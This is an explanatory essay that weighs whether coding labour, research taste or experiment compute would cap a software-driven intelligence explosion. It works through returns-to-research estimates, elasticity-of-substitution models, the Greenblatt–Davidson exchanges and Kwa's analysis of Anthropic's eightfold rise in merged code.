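# Does research taste or coding labour limit a software-driven intelligence explosion?

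## How AI could speed up AI research, and what that research needs

AI research and development makes AI systems more capable by inventing training methods, gathering data, writing the programs that train and run models, and running experiments to find out which changes help. People did nearly all of this work until recently, but AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Technical primer* (November 2026) that AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The institute reports that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

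Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea of this loop to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion".

The loop could run through chips or through software. Better chips take years because someone has to build the factories, but a company that finds a better training method can use the improved model in the next round of research almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on the software route. A software-driven intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software, with the stock of computer chips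 held fixed. This assumption isolates what software can do alone; nobody expects companies to stop buying chips. Progress that jumps to a faster but steady pace, or speeds up briefly and then fades, would not qualify.

### One project, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if the hardest passages came last in training. She has a dozen other ideas and has to decide whether this one is worth the effort. If she tests it, she has to choose how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and how many repeat runs she needs to tell a real gain from luck. These decisions require research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

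Next somebody has to sort the text by difficulty, alter the training program and find the bugs. This is coding labour, the work of implementing research. The runs then occupy chips for hours or weeks. They use experiment compute, which is separate from the computing power that trains a company's final models or serves its customers. The runs also take a little labour. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that large runs have to be spread over many machines and watched for signs of failure, and that someone may need to intervene quickly.

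If the new model scores slightly better, the researcher must judge whether the gain is real and whether it would persist in a model a hundred times larger, which a small experiment may not show. She then chooses whether to do a bigger run, try a variation or drop the idea. These judgements again require taste, and the next project starts from her choice.

The boundary between taste and coding is blurry in practice. Chan, Padarath and colleagues, for instance, count writing and debugging code as part of designing an experiment. But taste can be tested separately. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research taste in AI systems by having each model only propose experiments and interpret their results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, builds and runs them.

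The inputs can also partly substitute for one another. Good research taste and careful coding both save compute, because fewer experiments turn out to be uninformative or are ruined by bugs. A company with many chips can instead test hundreds of mediocre ideas. Much of the dispute over what limits an intelligence explosion is about how far this substitution can go.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

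"Software" in this debate covers nearly everything about an AI system except the chips: the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the data, and the scaffolding, meaning the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a task in steps. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computing power later systems need to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

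The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality halved roughly every 3.6 months from late 2021, although cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of the fall. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who gathered these figures in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), chose a working figure between the two, 6 months.

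Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company trains its next model with three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, its effective compute rises ninefold. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), put the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year and assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress.

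This measure is hard to apply to advances that let a model do things no earlier model could do, however much compute it used, because it is unclear how many doublings of efficiency those advances are worth. Eth and Davidson count an advance as one doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition puts all advances in the same unit, but it does not make these ones any easier to measure.

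### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

Most models of the explosion borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Write S for software efficiency and R for research effort. Then

growth rate of S = a × R^λ ÷ S^β

where *a* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, so that twice as many of them working at once achieve less than twice as much. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) is above zero and stands for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones go, or "fishing out". With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays put while S rises, and growth slows down.

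Now let AI do the research. The amount of AI labour a company can field is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its AI, as Ord sets out. If the chips are fixed, labour rises in step with S: double the efficiency and the same machines run twice as many artificial researchers. Put S in place of R in the equation and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Everything then depends on which exponent is larger. The literature usually expresses this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

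r = λ ÷ β

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last; if r is below 1, each takes longer; and if r is exactly 1, the pace is constant. Ord uses the same letter for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point.

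Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy case. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, later doublings are faster still, and the number of researchers goes to infinity eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first.

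Real efficiency will not become infinite, and Ord doubts anyone working in the field believes it will. A fixed set of chips can only do so much, and r must fall towards zero as software nears that limit, so the equation must eventually stop fitting. The claim is only that it could hold over a long enough stretch to matter.

Software could improve a lot within a year even if progress slows after AI takes over all of the research. Suppose software is doubling every month at that point. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, a roughly thirtyfold improvement in under a year. If r is 3, the doublings after the first month take 19 days, then 12, then about a week.

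A more basic reservation is that a rise in S, which stands for efficiency, allows more copies of a given mind to run but doesn't make that mind smarter. Ord remarks that the models really describe a labour explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. Ord thinks this simplification makes the models something of a lower bound, since AI could work on becoming smarter as well as more efficient. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether it leads the models to understate or overstate the potential for an explosion. Intelligence may matter far more to research than the number of copies does, but it has plausibly also grown much more slowly than effective compute.

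### What the returns have been so far

AI has not yet done all of AI research, so researchers estimate r from the history of human research. They compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

Computer vision is the best-documented case that Eth and Davidson use. Epoch found that efficiency in the field doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, and it measured effort by counting the different people who wrote papers on both vision and deep learning. The central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Most of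 these fields have little to do with modern language models.

Eth and Davidson then use judgement to adjust the figure. They raise it, perhaps by a factor of two, for improvements made after a model's main training, and plausibly by another factor of two for new capabilities that don't show up in efficiency data. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to roughly 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more chips for experiments every year, which they would not have in a software-driven explosion. Davidson and Houlden later estimated a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and gave about 60% odds that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first.

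Newer data give similar estimates of r before any adjustment for chips. Ho and Whitfill repeated the paper-counting exercise for vision, reinforcement learning and language models and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at such levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

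The people who produced these numbers acknowledge their flaws. Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a way of wiring a network that owes much to work in computer vision. Measures of output are even cruder, since Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it was constant. The Jones equation was built for economies whose inputs and outputs grow by a few per cent a year, while an explosion would multiply the research workforce by orders of magnitude in a few years.

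The adjustment for chips lowers the estimates of r the most. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of an AI company's research spending goes on computing power. On a standard economic assumption, a 1% rise in labour alone then raises research effort by only a third of 1%. This divides all their estimates of r by three, which brings every one below 1. The same historical record can therefore support an explosion or a fizzle, depending on how much research is held back when labour grows but the number of chips does not.

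### Three answers to what sets the limit

A second limitation of r is that the estimates treat research effort as a single input. The argument for an explosion assumes that AI supplies all the thinking in that effort, so R rises with S. If some necessary part of R stays fixed, R levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, and growth slows whatever the historical value of r.

One answer is coding labour. On this view, researchers have plenty of good ideas and enough chips to test them, but too few people to write the code. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If coding labour is the constraint, the decisive event is the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a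 leading AI project. Full automation of coding would complete the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and if r is above 1, the explosion could start at that point.

If research taste is the limit, automating coding speeds up research at first, but further acceleration has to wait for better taste. Experiments that took a week to build take an hour, but the queue fills with experiments that aren't worth running. A LessWrong post, *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, predicts that AI will contribute little to choosing experiments while its taste is worse than people's and chips are scarcer than ideas. It suggests there could be a very sudden spike once AI's taste surpasses that of the best humans. The milestone to watch for is therefore the point at which AI surpasses them, which might come soon after coding is automated or much later.

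Experiment compute could also be the limit. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people used to share, each could run only a thousandth as many experiments as each person did. Automated coding and human-level taste might then not be enough to start an explosion, because the definition of a software-driven explosion holds compute fixed. Better taste could still get more progress from the same compute. On the measure in *TasteVal*, a researcher with twice the taste of the baseline gets the same result in half the time on the same hardware.

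## What it means for one input to be the bottleneck

Calling coding, taste or compute "the bottleneck" can mean either of two things. The input may be scarce now, so that a little more of it would speed up research more than a little more of anything else. Or it may cap progress, so that research can't exceed some finite speed unless this input grows, however much of the others a company adds. An input can have either property without the other. Forecasts of an explosion depend mostly on the caps, because these forecasts concern what happens when one input becomes extremely abundant.

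Economists measure an input's scarcity by its elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as the percentage change in an output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more coding raises research output by 0.2%, and 1% more of everything else raises it by 0.8%, then coding is not the bottleneck. But these figures describe small changes from today's position, not the effect of a thousandfold increase.

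### Amdahl's law

The simplest model of a cap comes from computer design. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If b is the share of time the part used to take, and it now runs g times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − b) + b ÷ g)

A researcher's typical project might need 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 22 hours instead of 40, and she gets 1.8 times as much done. Even if the coding takes no time at all, the project still takes 20 hours, so better coding tools can at most double her output.

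Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amount of code for each hour of thought. Some research work is like that. If a person has to read every line of code, for example, writing it faster soon stops helping. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as its Claude models write it.

But the mix of inputs can change. Anthropic now has a version of Claude check proposed changes to its code, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Researchers can also use plentiful code to save thought. If a researcher has enough chips, she can have an agent write a program that tries fifty settings instead of working out which is likely to be best. She can also have it build a custom tool that makes confusing results easy to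 read. How far such replacements can go determines whether there is a ceiling and how high it is.

### When one input can stand in for another

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice for inputs that partly replace each other is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, applied it in July 2026 to a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else:

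Y = [b × C^ρ + (1 − b) × T^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here Y is her research output, C is the code she produces, and T is her other work, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. We choose units so that all three equal 1 before AI arrives, which makes b the share of her time that coding took then. The exponent ρ (rho) is a convenient way of writing σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other.

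Suppose AI makes coding g times faster and a researcher rearranges her week to get the most research done. In this model, she then uses g^σ times as much code for each unit of other work. If σ is 0, that ratio never changes, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5 and coding is a hundred times faster, she uses ten times as much code per unit of other work. If σ is 1, she uses a hundred times as much, which takes as many hours as before. If σ is above 1, code replaces other work so well that she spends more of her week coding than she used to.

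### The ceiling when coding is free

Now let coding become infinitely fast. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero as C grows and the code term drops out of the formula. If the researcher did no more thinking than before, her output would level off at (1 ÷ (1 − b))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)). But coding no longer takes any of her time, so she can move those hours to other work, and T rises from 1 to 1 ÷ (1 − b). Multiplying the two gains gives

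maximum researcher uplift = (1 ÷ (1 − b))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Researcher uplift is the amount of research a person does in a given time with AI, divided by the amount she would do without it. If coding took half her time before AI, then b is 0.5 and the ceiling on uplift is 2 raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − σ). The table gives the uplift at several coding speeds.

| Elasticity σ | Coding 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Coding free |
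|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |

Two people can therefore agree that coding once took half of a researcher's time, and that AI will soon do all of it, and still disagree about whether this doubles her output or multiplies it by 32. The claim that "coding saturates" is about σ. Early experience doesn't settle the disagreement, because with coding ten times faster, the table's four rows range only from 1.8 to 3.2, a gap that errors in measuring productivity could easily hide. The rows separate widely only at higher coding speeds, where σ would determine whether an Automated Coder is transformative or disappointing.

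A ceiling can also be too far away to matter much. At σ = 0.8, the researcher gets halfway to her ceiling of 32 only when coding is about 14,000 times faster. Whether that counts as saturation depends on how much coding labour will actually become available.

The ceiling also depends on the share b. Kwa uses 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but he is quite unsure of it. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.8 if coding took a quarter of the time and 25 if it took four fifths. Anthropic in effect appeals to a large b when it argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good taste, because setting directions is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction were 5% of the hours people used to spend, and AI took over all the rest, even Amdahl's law would allow a twentyfold uplift. But this argument counts far more than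 coding in b, and it assumes that people can set directions for twenty times as many projects just as well.

All these figures are for researcher uplift. The progress speed-up, or how many times faster AI research advances, would be smaller because the researchers have no more chips than before. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the rate of progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55 when compute stays the same. By that rule, a fourfold uplift makes progress about 2.1 times faster.

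The CES function also gives lower ceilings when the fixed input is compute. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) uses it this way, with all thinking and coding as one input and compute as the other. Researchers can use time saved on coding to think, but not to add compute. The second gain in the derivation therefore disappears, so with equal weights on the two inputs the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 2 rather than 4. Davidson calls any case with σ below 1 a "hard bottleneck", though his ceilings range from a doubling of speed to a more than thousandfold increase as σ approaches 1.

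### How scarcity and caps come apart

With b at 0.5, coding and other work start out equally scarce, since 1% more of either adds about half a per cent to output. Yet if σ is below 1, holding either one fixed caps output, however much the other grows. If b is instead 0.1 and σ is 1, 1% more other work adds nine times as much to output as 1% more coding. Any manager would call other work the bottleneck, but it doesn't cap output. Even without a cap, coding would have to become a million times faster to raise output fourfold.

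The scarce input also changes as AI improves. In Kwa's model, the percentage gain from making coding 1% faster equals the share of her time that the researcher still spends coding. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold speed-up in coding reduces that share from 50% to 9%, so further speed-ups help little. At σ = 1, the share stays at 50%. Kwa points out that companies could therefore learn about σ by recording how their researchers' hours shift. This works only if researchers divide their time sensibly, because if they write more code just because it has become fun, σ will look higher than it is.

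A bigger weakness is the assumption that σ is constant. A company automates the replaceable work first, so what remains may be harder to replace. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that needs two algorithms to run. If each uses half of the compute and AI can improve only one, total compute use can fall by at most half. Early gains are strong, but then the elasticity drops towards zero, producing what they call a "growth spurt". Substitution could also become easier over time. Davidson cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that inputs replace each other poorly at first and much better once people have reorganised production around the abundant one. A workforce of fast AI researchers might do that reorganising in days or weeks. Davidson also notes that the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in many economic studies, whereas an intelligence explosion would change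 it by orders of magnitude.

### Bob and the man with the abacus

Every ceiling in this model is a multiple of the current speed of progress, so it depends on the starting point. Greenblatt made this point in a comment on Davidson's post. He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Bob could take an elasticity from the economics literature, give labour and compute equal weight, and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make AI progress only about four times faster. Real companies already outpace Bob by far more than that. Greenblatt also imagined a world with today's researchers but only a man with an abacus for a computer. Those researchers could use the same reasoning to conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

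Bob wrongly assumes that his mix of inputs is balanced. Greenblatt asked why anyone should assume the same of today's mix. Compute has grown much faster than the research workforce, so he argued that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the two had just now come into balance.

Davidson replied that people can check whether the two inputs are balanced. AI companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute, so more of either input must be valuable. In Bob's world nobody would pay for another chip, since Bob can't use the ones he has. Bob would know he was the bottleneck and would not give the two inputs equal weight.

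The arithmetic supports Davidson on this narrow point. In his equation, a ρ of −0.4 means a σ of about 0.7 and a ceiling of roughly 6 times today's speed. Cutting the workforce from 4,000 people to one who thinks ten times more slowly makes progress about 7,000 times slower. Bob is then around 40,000-fold below the ceiling, rather than fourfold, and almost all the benefit of any extra resources would come from labour. The equation gives Bob a sensible answer once he puts in the right weights. The thought experiment is therefore an argument against quoting a ceiling without evidence about the starting point.

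Greenblatt also made a stronger argument, from history. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has varied by around eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, while the human labour devoted to frontier research has varied by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly worthless, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on ever cheaper chips, but they are not. Davidson found this "pretty compelling" against his simple version of the model and moved towards a higher σ.

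Another participant objected that compute had also become vastly cheaper relative to wages. Unless σ is zero, companies would respond by buying more chips per researcher, so the growing ratio means little until it is compared with the change in price. The objection doesn't defeat the budget argument, because if σ were well below 1, chips would still have fallen as a share of total spending. But the budget argument assumes that raw computing power is the input that matters.

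### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, develops the same idea by comparing three companies. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland is a forecaster, published the post. Each company gets the same total amount of computing, equal to 10 million years of work by an H100, a standard AI chip. The companies differ in the number and skill of their staff and in how long the staff have to use the computing.

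| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated all its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times faster than a person. To illustrate that speed, the thought experiment gives AutomatedCorp 50 years to work with the same total compute. The comparison excludes side effects of the longer period, such as AutomatedCorp's chance to run a single training job for five years.

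The argument compares NormalCorp first with SlowCorp, then with AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If losing that much time, staff and talent slows research at least tenfold, then gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be only a little faster, has to explain the difference.

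A CES function with σ below 1 provides such an explanation. With σ at 0.5, compute fixed and equal starting weights, fifty times less labour makes progress about 25 times slower, while fifty times more makes it only about twice as fast. At σ = 1, the slowdown and the speedup are both about sevenfold. Someone can therefore be confident that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still think that AutomatedCorp has a low ceiling. The comparison persuades only someone who already doubts that today's mix is balanced or that σ is low.

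Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection with the example of a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would hardly help. They doubt that AI research resembles the field, for the same historical reason as in the Bob exchange: compute has already changed by more than seven orders of magnitude without making either input useless. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and have only median researchers. For the aliens, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks much like the human step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Unless people can show that human researchers happen to be near a limit, they have no more reason than the aliens to assume that the gains stop just above their own level. This argument shifts the burden of proof, but it can't replace evidence about the limit. The salaries and requests for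 chips that Davidson mentions are evidence of a kind that the aliens would lack.

The post also tries to correct for cruder asymmetries. Large teams duplicate work, so SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many people as NormalCorp. It is hard to get anything started in a week, and Greenblatt concedes that this probably hurts SlowCorp more than an extra 49 years would help AutomatedCorp.

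One reader, commenting on *Slow corporations*, thought the problem went deeper. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody has developed methods for working that way. A company suddenly put in that position would struggle, but much of its trouble would come from habits suited to a different ratio of people to chips, and AutomatedCorp gets no matching advantage. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp whose whole field developed under the same constraints, with training runs that finish in a day and far more automated searching. Such a company would still lag behind NormalCorp, but the reader found it very hard to guess by how much. If the step down is really a factor of three rather than ten, the case for a large step up is weaker too.

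Davidson objected in the same discussion that the scarce input may be large experiments rather than compute. A "near-frontier" experiment uses, say, 1% as much compute as the biggest training run of its day. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run may have stayed flat or fallen since 2012. If so, history doesn't provide the test that Greenblatt relies on. Davidson asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced today's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a final training run perhaps a thousand times smaller, which would let it run many experiments close to that scale. He estimated that this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which is worthwhile only if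 abundant labour makes research many times faster at the smaller scale.

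## How far would unlimited coding labour carry research?

Greenblatt and Lifland gave AutomatedCorp a staff of AIs that are outstanding at every part of research. AI companies may first reach a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which would replace only their coding staff. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an AI meets this milestone if a leading AI project of today would move as fast with the AI replacing all its human coders as it would with human coders who had no AI help. The AI may use at most 5% of the project's computing power.

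An AI that only just passes supplies as much coding as one company's staff did unaided, which is far from unlimited. The supply would probably grow quickly, since the company could use more chips for coding and newer models would be better and cheaper to run.

With the Automated Coder, people still supply the research taste until AI reaches the model's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human's. Between the two milestones, the forecasters expect further gains in coding to matter less and less as experiment compute becomes the constraint. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, guesses that AI's taste will already be improving significantly by the time agents make coding 10 or 100 times faster. If so, people might not have to supply the taste for long.

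### Eight times as much code

Companies that have automated much of their coding offer some evidence about what happens as coding labour becomes abundant. During Anthropic's first four years, the amount of code its engineers merged into the company's shared codebase each day stayed about the same. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, engineers were merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

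Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but no one had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of output would exaggerate their value.

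Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases in such an estimate.

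### From code to research

In July 2026, Kwa worked out what an eightfold increase in code output (M = 8) implies for researcher uplift. M can differ from the speed-up in coding, because researchers may also have changed how many hours they spend coding. For example, someone who codes 16 times faster for half as many hours produces eight times as much code.

Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If the elasticity σ is 1, they still spend half their time coding, so coding must be eight times faster. The research uplift is M^b, where M is the coding speedup and b is the share of time that coding took before AI. This gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

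For other values of σ, the production function from the previous section gives two equations. With U for researcher uplift and g for the speed-up in coding,

U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Given M and b, the value of σ determines g and U. The table lists Kwa's solutions and adds the ceiling that the same model implies with unlimited coding labour.

| Elasticity σ | Implied coding speed-up | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | Ceiling on uplift |
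|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | none |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | none |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | none |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | none |

The uplift barely changes between rows, even though they describe very different ways of working. At σ = 0.5, extra code is a poor substitute for thought, which ought to keep the uplift low. But researchers would then have cut back on coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if each hour of coding had become 23 times as productive. The hours they saved would have given other work two thirds more time. At σ = 2, code replaces thought well, so researchers spend most of the week coding, but each hour of coding is only about five times as productive.

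These effects cancel almost exactly at one particular value of M. For σ close to 1, Kwa finds that

change in ln U ≈ b(1 − b) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, so M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that, so σ has little effect on the uplift there. It will matter more if code output keeps growing. At a hundred times the old level, the same equations give an uplift of 10 for σ = 1 but only 3.8 for σ = 0.5. The uplift also depends heavily on b, the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. At Anthropic's figure, with σ = 1, the uplift is 1.7 if b is a quarter and 4.8 if b is three quarters.

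Kwa's method can estimate today's uplift without determining how much unlimited coding labour would raise research output. If σ is 0.5, Anthropic's researchers already have an uplift of 2.75 out of a possible 4, and unlimited coding labour would raise their output by less than 50%. If σ is 0.7, their output could still more than triple.

### What the eightfold figure rules out

Strict complementarity, the case where σ is 0 and Amdahl's law holds exactly, doesn't fit the eightfold rise in code. In that case, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double the rest of their work, so they could use only twice as much code. Researchers could use eight times as much only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of their time.

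Values of σ just above zero fit the numbers, but Kwa finds their implications implausible. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be 114 times faster, and researchers would spend about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week on it. Kwa thinks the real speed-up is below 23 times and that Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17% of their time coding, so σ is probably at least 0.5.

This lower bound depends on what counts as time spent coding. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months. People in that position still spend hours instructing agents and reviewing the agents' work. If those hours count as coding, the share of time spent coding could easily exceed 17%, but if they count as thinking or management, it could be close to zero. The evidence against a low σ would then mostly disappear.

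The inference also assumes that researchers wouldn't produce eight times as much code unless they had a use for it. Someone who is confident that σ is low could instead conclude that much of the new code does little for research.

### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

AI probably doesn't speed up all code equally. People check the program that controls a month-long training run more carefully than a script that draws one graph, because a mistake in it could waste a lot of money. Kwa built a second version of his model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. He treated the two as hard to substitute for each other, and assumed that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If each kind took half of all coding time before AI, low-stakes coding would now be about 23 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, for an uplift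 of 2.5. The uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the mixes that Kwa considers plausible, with low-stakes code taking between 30% and 90% of coding time.

Both versions count a line of AI code as equal to a line of the same kind from a person, but AI code tends to be wordier. Using data from METR's trial of early-2025 tools, Kwa estimated that developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central estimate of 1.8 reduces it to about 4.4, which lowers the uplift in the two-part model to between 1.8 and 2.1.

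Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about half of the eightfold figure. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and he has the impression that the newer models are not much wordier. He concedes that bloat could get worse as coding speeds up, because researchers without time to read their code won't notice it.

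The quality of AI-written code is hard to judge from outside. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real bug reports. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers showing that by May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than individual output. Many Anthropic staff, however, believe that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 but had caught up by mid-2026.

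Code can also be concise, correct and barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used agents to chart all the dependencies between tasks in a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, calls such things "Cadillac tasks", meaning that they are nice to have but weren't worth the work they took without AI. Kwa argues that they must have some value, because if AI makes a task 25 times faster and a sensible researcher chooses to do it, the task must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as equally laborious code that she would have written by hand. With a minimum that low, a large amount of code could still have little effect on research.

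Researchers may also not be so sensible if they enjoy working with agents or if company policy encourages it. Kwa expects this distortion to grow as uplift rises, whereas wordiness should inflate the count by a more constant factor.

Nate Rush, another METR researcher, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa relied too heavily on a single metric. He suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless, leaving roughly 2.5 times as much real code as before. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also questioned which people the figure covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past year, including people who build products rather than do research. Kwa accepts that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in product jobs.

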